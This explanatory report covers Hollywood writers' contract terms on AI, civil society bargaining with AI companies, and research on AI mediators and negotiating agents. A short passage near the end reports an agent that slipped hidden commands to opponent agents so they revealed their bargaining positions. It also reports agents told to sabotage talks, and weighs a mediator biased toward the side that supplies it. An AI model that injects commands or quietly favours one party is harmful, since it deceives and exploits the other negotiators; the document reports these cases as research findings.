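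Studios mostly can't use AI-generated text to pay writers less. A rewrite has a lower minimum fee than an original screenplay, so a studio might generate a screenplay and hire a writer to fix it, hoping to pay only for a rewrite. Under Article 72, the studio has to tell the writer that the text came from AI and pay at least the full screenplay minimum, plus the extra amount due when a writer starts from nothing. The AI draft also doesn't count as source material when the guild decides who gets credit.

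A studio can instruct a writer to base a script on AI text, but it can't require the writer to write with a program such as ChatGPT. It can require the use of an AI tool that checks for plagiarism. A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's consent. Article 72 does not expressly forbid a studio from filming an AI script without hiring a writer, although separate staffing rules require writers on many series. The copyright problem also gives studios a reason to involve a human, so they may have given up less in this part of the deal than the length of the strike suggests.

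The guild did not get what it demanded on AI training. Article 72 leaves the question to the courts, and both sides keep whatever legal rights they have. The studios may therefore train AI on scripts they own unless some other law or contract prevents it.

The rule on fees removes an obvious way to save money with AI, so the media executive Barry Diller was too harsh when he told CNBC that the writers had ended up with "a paragraph that protected nothing from no one". But the rule protects only the minimum fee. The AMPTP said that writers' weekly fees often exceed the minimum, and Article 72 doesn't stop a studio from offering a well-paid writer less because AI has already produced a draft.

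### What the guild traded in 2026

Before the next round of talks, the guild's negotiators said that these protections had held up, and they now demanded money as well. The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI* quoted John August, a co-chair of the negotiating committee, who accepted that the studios own the copyright in the scripts. He argued that writers have always received a share when studios reuse their work, so they should also be paid for AI training and for whatever the AI then produces. The negotiators said they were willing to strike again.

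The Writers Guild of America and the Hollywood studios reached a deal on 4 April 2026, after only three weeks of talks. The guild urgently needed money for its health fund, which rising medical costs and a shortage of work had depleted. The studios wanted a contract longer than the usual three years. According to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood's Labor Talks*, the studios opened by offering a large increase in health contributions and hoped the guild would accept a longer contract in return.

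The Writers Guild of America's deal with the companies is an example of logrolling, in which each side gives way on some issues to gain on others. In its summary of the deal, the guild projected $280 million in new health contributions from the companies over four years (WGA, 2026). In return, the guild accepted a fourth year on the contract, and its members accepted higher premiums and a higher earnings threshold for coverage.

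The guild got much less on AI. The contract text from WGA (2026) requires a studio to notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system. The clause doesn't require this notice before the licence takes effect. If the guild asks, the studio must meet to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but it doesn't have to pay them anything. The clause covers only paid licences to outside companies for AI systems that the public can use, so a studio that trains its own private model on the same scripts doesn't have to give notice.

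| Guild's demand in May 2023 | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't write or rewrite scripts | Studios can generate text, but must disclose it to a writer who works from it and pay as if the writer had started from nothing | No change |
| AI text can't be source material | Won | No change |
| No training on guild members' scripts | Left to the courts | Notice of some licences, and a meeting if the guild asks |

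The studios argued that there was little money to share. AMPTP cited the collapse of Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI as evidence that licensing scripts to AI companies wasn't yet a real business. That is a fair point, but it also means that promising to share the income would have cost the studios very little in 2026. Their refusal makes more sense if they thought the income might be large later.

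The extra year weakens the guild's position on AI in particular. The technology changes every few months, but the guild's contract now runs until May 2030, so it must wait a year longer before it can threaten a strike over AI. August pointed out that the guild had agreed to four-year contracts in the 1960s and 1970s and later returned to three. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) called the fourth year a "pretty notable concession" and the AI terms fairly light. It also noted that the guild's own employees were striking at the time, which probably made another fight with the studios less appealing.

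### Why the strike produced enforceable terms

The studios first offered an annual meeting on AI, but the deal they finally signed included a rule about pay. Their position changed during the writers' strike, which is decent evidence that the strike helped. It isn't proof, because Hollywood's actors also went on strike in July 2023 and the studios had their own worries about copyright.

The guild also had advantages that a parents' group or a privacy charity lacks. American labour law requires employers to bargain in good faith with their workers' union, so the studios couldn't refuse to meet. The studios also negotiated as a group, so none had to fear that a concession would help its rivals. And the guild already had a contract with a way to enforce it. A writer who gets the wrong fee can take the claim to an arbitrator, and the 2026 agreement adds arbitrators in Los Angeles and New York.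 Writers work inside the productions, so they can notice some violations, though they might miss one if a studio hides that a draft came from AI.

The same union got only notice and a meeting on AI training. One likely reason is that a strike stops new scripts but doesn't stop a studio from licensing the ones it already owns. The union could still have struck over training, since a strike hurts a studio's whole business, but it would have had to ask members to give up months of pay over income that didn't exist yet.

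The guild has also sought leverage through the courts and legislation. According to its *Artificial Intelligence* guide (2026), it joined briefs in October 2026 supporting the New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI, and it backed a California bill that would make developers tell copyright owners how they had used their work. If the courts decide that AI companies need permission to train on scripts, licences will become more valuable and the guild will have more to bargain over in 2030.

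### Consultation without leverage

The annual meetings that the studios offered in 2023 resemble what most civil society groups get from AI companies. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with AI practitioners suggesting that commercial labs tend to ask the public for quick input on narrow questions. Labs rarely involve the public early enough for people to help decide what problem a product should solve or whether to build it.

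Consultation can still change a developer's rules. After its public vote on rules for Claude, Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights to the rules for its Claude 3 models and credited the vote. But the participants had no way to make Anthropic adopt another suggestion or to stop it from dropping this one later.

International AI summits are harder to influence, partly because many groups can't attend. CIVICUS's respondents described expensive travel, strict visa rules and discussions held in English. One Nigerian organisation said that companies often dominate the discussion even when civil society is invited, and that small groups are "left to adapt to systems we had no say in shaping". These are the groups' own accounts, and they can't show whether wider attendance would have changed the outcomes. Summit declarations are also usually voluntary, so a group would struggle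 to enforce one even if it contained the group's preferred wording.

Civil society groups seem to have had more effect on legislation. In Brazil, they helped defeat a light-touch AI bill that industry favoured, and legislators began work on a stricter one. In Europe, 150 organisations worked together to get human rights protections into the EU's AI Act. Legislators can write binding rules and have reasons to care what organised voters think. But neither success is secure. Brazil had not passed the stricter bill when CIVICUS published its findings, and the European Commission had proposed delaying parts of the AI Act and weakening some of its safeguards. Companies can also keep paying lobbyists after a law passes, when a coalition of charities may have already spent its grant.

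### Who can concede on other people's behalf

Writers Guild members voted 4,282 to 456 to approve the 2026 contract (WGA, 2026). The vote gives the negotiators clear authority to give up an extra year of bargaining on the members' behalf.

Even a union's authority can look weak. Hollywood's actors approved a four-year contract in June 2026, and their union said it had agreed to the fourth year only after employers made it worthwhile. The vote was 91% in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026), but only about 19% of eligible members voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026), so roughly 17% actively approved the deal. Many of those who didn't vote may have been content, since everyone expected the deal to pass, and they at least had the chance to vote no.

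People outside the guild had no vote on what it conceded in 2026, but a student who hopes to write for television in 2029 will have to accept those concessions.

Most advocacy groups have no ratification vote. Nobody asked the families of harmed children to approve Common Sense Media's deal with OpenAI, for example. This is a problem for the company as well as the families, because the group can't promise that its allies will stop campaigning. Citizens' assemblies have a similar weakness. Cohen and Suzor point out that the participants often lack both the mandate and the knowledge to speak for people who aren't there. With a general-purpose model, it is hard even to list those people, because new uses keep affecting new groups.

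Critics of these processes also worry that a company gains more from a group's presence than the group does. Cohen and Suzor cite Sherry Arnstein, who argued in 1969 that participation lets powerful organisations claim to have considered all sides while changing nothing. A charity's name on a press release can reassure customers and legislators even if the company rejected everything the charity asked for.

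Some groups refuse to take part in talks, or object to the agenda. Disha Verma, a programme manager at the Tech Global Institute, told CIVICUS that there is plenty of money in India for work on AI guardrails, but none for asking whether the police or welfare offices need AI. If the talks cover only how to use a system, a group that wants nobody to use it cannot make its main argument.

Groups that negotiate can argue that somebody will write the terms even if they stay away. Hollywood writers began by demanding a ban on AI scripts and settled for a rule about pay. If they had refused to discuss anything less than a ban, studios might now be paying them only rewrite fees to fix AI drafts. Groups that take part also learn how the system works and whom to pressure next time.

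Negotiating with AI companies and criticizing them from outside can both be right, and the two approaches can help each other. A negotiator gets a better offer if the company knows that tougher groups will attack a weak one, much as a union leader benefits from members who might reject a deal. But this works only if the negotiator is willing to leave the talks, and a group that depends on the company for funding or access may not be.

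A group can also protect itself by insisting on the right to publish what it asked for and what the company refused. Outsiders could then judge whether the group had any influence or only lent the company its name. The Writers Guild doesn't fully have this protection because its meetings with the studios about their AI plans are subject to confidentiality agreements. Its own members may not find out what the studios told it.

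## What experiments with AI negotiators and mediators show

An AI mediator could question each side in private and look for concessions the negotiators have missed, or AI agents could do the bargaining themselves. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly in separate experiments. A model that helps people agree may be a poor negotiator, and an agreement between AI agents may not help anyone.

### The Habermas Machine

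The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind tested in 2023. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which 5,734 people in the UK discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

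The members of a group, usually five people, never talk to one another. Each privately writes a short opinion. One language model drafts 16 possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The machine uses these predictions to simulate an election. It does this several times and shows the winning drafts to the group, whose members rank them themselves. They then write criticisms of the top statement, and the machine drafts revised versions in the same way.

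Suppose five people discuss whether the police may scan crowds with face recognition. Two want a ban, two want no restrictions, and the fifth wants scanning only with a judge's permission. If scanning with permission is the other four people's second choice, it beats a ban by three votes to two and unrestricted scanning by the same margin, although only one person ranked it first. The machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, picks an option that beats every other option head to head, as this one does. It uses only people's rankings, not how strongly they feel. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that a rule based on strength of feeling would be easier to manipulate by exaggerating.

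To compare the machine with people, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups as a mediator and offered them a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Professional mediators might have done better. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

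The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average after mediation. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions, which is good evidence that the mediation mattered. But views also converged when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the effect may come from mediation in general. The machine's clearest advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds instead of minutes.

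The AI mediator's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions got a weight of about 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

### Replications and criticisms

Tessler and colleagues reproduced their main results in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. No outside team appears to have published a replication.

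*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted people to steer their discussions towards consensus, so a machine built to maximise endorsement may rest on a misunderstanding of what deliberation is for. It also reports Palomo Hernández's point that choices about training data and vote counting build in a particular view of democracy. The machine's designers reply that a group statement can describe a continuing disagreement.

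Aiming for agreement is easier to defend in a deployment dispute, because the parties eventually have to sign something. The greater danger in such a dispute is that they agree to a vague statement that each side reads differently. Tessler and colleagues worry that a machine trained to win endorsement from very large groups would produce short, bland statements.

Large groups also make mistakes harder to catch, because nobody can easily check whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions includes opinions the model made up. The designers suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages so people can inspect every step.

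*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study didn't test what they thought of the AI's output.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, noting that even willing participants have to read, write and come back for each round. But AI representatives might agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found this tendency even though a reasoning puzzle gives nobody a political position to defend. A ministry that consulted simulated citizens might therefore find a consensus that real citizens don't share.

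### Helping people make a better deal

Public deliberation rarely requires anyone to give up something they own. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested AI mediation in a sale, using a procedure Raiffa proposed in 1985. The parties first make a deal on their own, and a mediator then looks for another that both would prefer.

In one experiment, pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. In some pairs, the language model GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person confidentially and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals and added terms that people had forgotten, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. People with the mediator rated their satisfaction at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with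 4.9 for those without it.

The order matters because revealing a secret is less risky after the parties have agreed on a price. If Mohan tells Aruna while they are haggling over her house that he must move in by June, she could charge him more. Once they have signed at £60,000, he can tell her, and she may be happy to leave early.

Older software for improving finished deals did much worse. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. That software relied on preferences stated before the talks, and the parties had to reopen the negotiation themselves. A language model can collect people's current preferences and draft the new terms for them.

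The satisfaction scores are weaker evidence than the acceptance rate. Pairs without the mediator had no interview, so some of the difference could come from the extra attention the other pairs received. Nobody checked whether the new terms were worth anything in practice. Participants also knew that they weren't competing with each other for the bonus. A ministry and a developer would have more reason to keep secrets, even after signing, because they will negotiate again. For example, a ministry that admits it can't work without a system may get worse terms when it renews the contract.

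#### When people are angry

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested mediation in an argument over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted a refund, the seller refused, and each had posted a bad review of the other. People played the seller and an AI model played the buyer. Each dispute had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator.

With the AI mediator, 47% of disputes ended without a deal, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. With only 164 disputes, these differences could easily be chance. But the AI suggested trade-offs far more often than the human mediators did, at 38% of its opportunities to speak compared with 7%. Sellers did better with the AI than with a human mediator when the two sides had very different priorities. The two sides' combined points showed the same pattern, but it narrowly missed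 the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Sellers' messages became less negative after the AI intervened but not after a human did. Another AI model rated the emotions, and its ratings matched people's moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear.

This is decent evidence that AI can find trades (logrolling) that novice mediators miss, but it doesn't show that AI can get a deal in talks that would otherwise fail. Both kinds of mediator could also see how much each side valued each issue, and getting that information may be the hardest part of mediating a real dispute.

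A calmer conversation doesn't always produce a concession. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which an AI assistant suggested messages to people in divisive political chats. Their partners thought the conversations were better, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, but participants' policy positions stayed the same.

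People may also turn down the most effective help. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players in a bargaining game had access to an adviser, a coach that commented on their plans, or a delegate that acted for them and that they couldn't overrule. According to Yang and Nyarko, players preferred the adviser but got better results with the delegate. A minister who has to defend a contract in public would also have good reason to prefer an adviser.

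### Agents that bargain without people

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) turned a classroom exercise into a game for six language-model agents. One plays a company that wants to build something such as an airport. Another provides the budget and has a veto, as a government department might. The others include environmentalists who want limits on the project, groups that would benefit from it (as a construction union might) and groups it would harm.

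The agents negotiate over five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each agent has secret scores for the options, and a deal can give it at most 100 points. It also has a minimum score it needs to accept a deal. Suppose the environmentalists get 45 points for strict habitat protection and 30 for a smaller site, and need 60. They can accept strict protection with a large site only if the other three issues give them at least 15 points.

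A deal passes if at least five of the six parties, including the company and the funder, reach their minimum. In the standard game, 55 deals pass, and 12 of those meet the minimums of all six parties. The agents take 24 turns in total, and then the company makes a final proposal.

Agents running on GPT-4, the strongest model tested, reached a passing deal in 81% of games but satisfied all six parties in only 33%. In nearly half of the games, the deal left out one party, which could not be the company or the funder because both had vetoes.

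The researchers also told some agents to be greedy, which meant getting as much as possible while still wanting a deal. In other games, they told one agent to sabotage the talks by pushing for deals that would isolate one party.

| How the agents behave | Games that end in a deal |
|---|---|
| All six compromise | 81% |
| The company is greedy | 27% |
| One party that wants limits on the project is greedy | 57% |
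| Two parties that benefit from the project are greedy | 65% |
| A saboteur chooses its own victim | 63% |
| A saboteur has an assigned victim | 58% |

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each version only 20 times, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but a greedy company clearly did the most damage. A less capable company agent also did harm, and the success rate fell to 50% when that agent ran on the older GPT-3.5 and the others ran on GPT-4.

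#### A competition among negotiators

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and held about 120,000 negotiations with each other over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer.

Agents with warm (friendly and sympathetic) instructions reached more deals. In the tenancy and job talks, they also created more value overall and earned more points themselves. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more.

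These results are compatible, because a negotiator can earn less per deal but more in total by making more deals. In ten attempts, an agent that makes nine deals for 50 points each earns 450 points, while one that makes six deals for 60 points each earns 360. The researchers didn't assign warmth at random, though, and people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

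The overall winner was protected against prying opponents and was instructed to work out its goals, limits and likely trades before it started talking. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for both creating and claiming value.

#### What newer models can do

Models tested in 2026 almost always reach a deal over price if one is worth making. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models running a simulated business failed to reach a deal with honest suppliers in only 73 of 12,060 negotiations. The models differed more in the prices they got. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, captured 81% of the range between the worst and best possible prices, and the weakest captured 60%. Accepting the supplier's first offer would have captured 50%.

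In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), the same Claude model agreed in 98% of the cases where a deal was worth making and in none where it wasn't. It earned 74% of what a negotiator with full information could have earned. Stronger models have since come out, so these figures probably understate current ability.

Negotiators that concede slowly can still lose deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly as a seller and took 73% of the gains, but it reached a deal 92% of the time, the lowest rate among sellers. OpenAI's o3 opened with aggressive demands and then conceded enough to close, so it won a high share of the gains and reached deals at a high rate.

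These agents can get good bargaining results and still be unreliable models of human or institutional behaviour, or even of rational play. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) included a supply-chain game in which delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller. In theory, the buyer should have got 13% of the gains, but buyers running on three families of models got between 35% and 53%. Either the buyers bargained very well, or the sellers failed to use their advantage. A ministry that used such agents to simulate a supplier might badly misjudge what a deadline would achieve.

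In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents also spent a week buying and selling real belongings for the company's employees. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees took part and that the 186 deals were worth just over $4,000. Sellers with the stronger of two models earned $2.68 more per item, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average price. The people with the weaker model didn't clearly notice that they were doing worse.

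That last result is worrying for civil society groups, because a charity with a cheap agent could get a worse deal from a company with an excellent one and still leave the talks satisfied.

### What could go wrong with an AI mediator

A mediator that belongs to one side could favour it without proposing anything the other side would refuse. In the three-issue trade over children's chatbots, both sides did better with a 60–70 or a 75–60 split than with 50–50. A mediator supplied by the developer could always propose 75–60, and the advocacy group would accept. The mediator could be biased in this way even though the right to refuse protects the group from ending up worse off than before.

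Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that some legal scholars doubt a company can be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. They think this conflict matters less when the mediator serves two people in a single sale and makes no money from their information. It would matter a lot if OpenAI were a party to a dispute and the mediator ran on one of its models. The two sides could choose the model together and test it by swapping their names in the same case. The test would at least reveal a crude preference for one side.

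A mediator can also be unfair by accident. Tessler and colleagues warn that a model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

AI negotiators may reveal confidential positions. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' game, GPT-3.5 revealed its secret scores in 25% of its public messages despite instructions not to, while GPT-4 never did. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, one entrant's agent sent messages with hidden commands that made its opponents disclose their bargaining positions. It claimed more value than any other agent, but ranked in the bottom 4% on opponents' ratings of how they felt about the negotiation.

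Those models are old, but a mediator is an especially attractive target because it holds both sides' secrets. Fear of a leak alone could make it useless, because a defence ministry won't reveal classified plans to a mediator it doesn't trust. Without them, the mediator can't work out which limits would barely interfere with the ministry's work.

Scored games also avoid much of what makes real disputes difficult, because the researchers decide in advance what the parties want and which options exist. An agent in Abdelnabi's game can choose among 720 deals, but it can't invent a new one, as Follett did in the library when she opened a window in the next room. Scores also leave out people's reasons, as Edelman and colleagues point out.

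Real interests can change during the talks. Hale and Gratch asked sellers to divide 100 points among the issues before and after the argument about the jersey, and the two rankings correlated only moderately (0.58). Careless answering may explain some of the difference. But if a short argument over a jersey can change what people want, months of talks about surveillance probably can too.

Finally, endorsing a statement doesn't commit anyone to act on it. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could support easier asylum rules without having to change anything themselves. A ministry could likewise endorse a limit on surveillance and then interpret it loosely. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, the revised deals replaced the originals, but nobody had to deliver a real web domain. AI can help draft inspection rights and penalties, but somebody else still has to enforce them.

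### Use in real deployment disputes

None of these experiments involved a real dispute over deploying AI. Public accounts of the Pentagon talks, California's chatbot law and Hollywood's contracts don't mention an AI mediator, though a party could have used one privately.

The closest real-world parallel to these experiments is in public consultation. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to influence how its AI behaves. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the programme in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and found that the teams shared several assumptions they rarely discussed. They recommend other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. The teams' projects gathered opinions but didn't settle a dispute between parties who could each refuse to sign an agreement.

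Yang and Nyarko's procedure might have suited OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A mediator could have suggested that OpenAI test each update to its safeguards on a list of the Pentagon's routine tasks before installing it. Both sides might have liked that, and neither would have had to reopen the argument about lawful use.

A mediator would have found it much harder to help Anthropic, which never reached a first deal to improve. It could still have asked the department in confidence whether it planned to analyse commercial data on Americans. If the department had no such plans, it could have accepted Anthropic's limit with little downside except the precedent. But if it did plan to analyse the data, the two sides really disagreed, and better wording wouldn't have helped.
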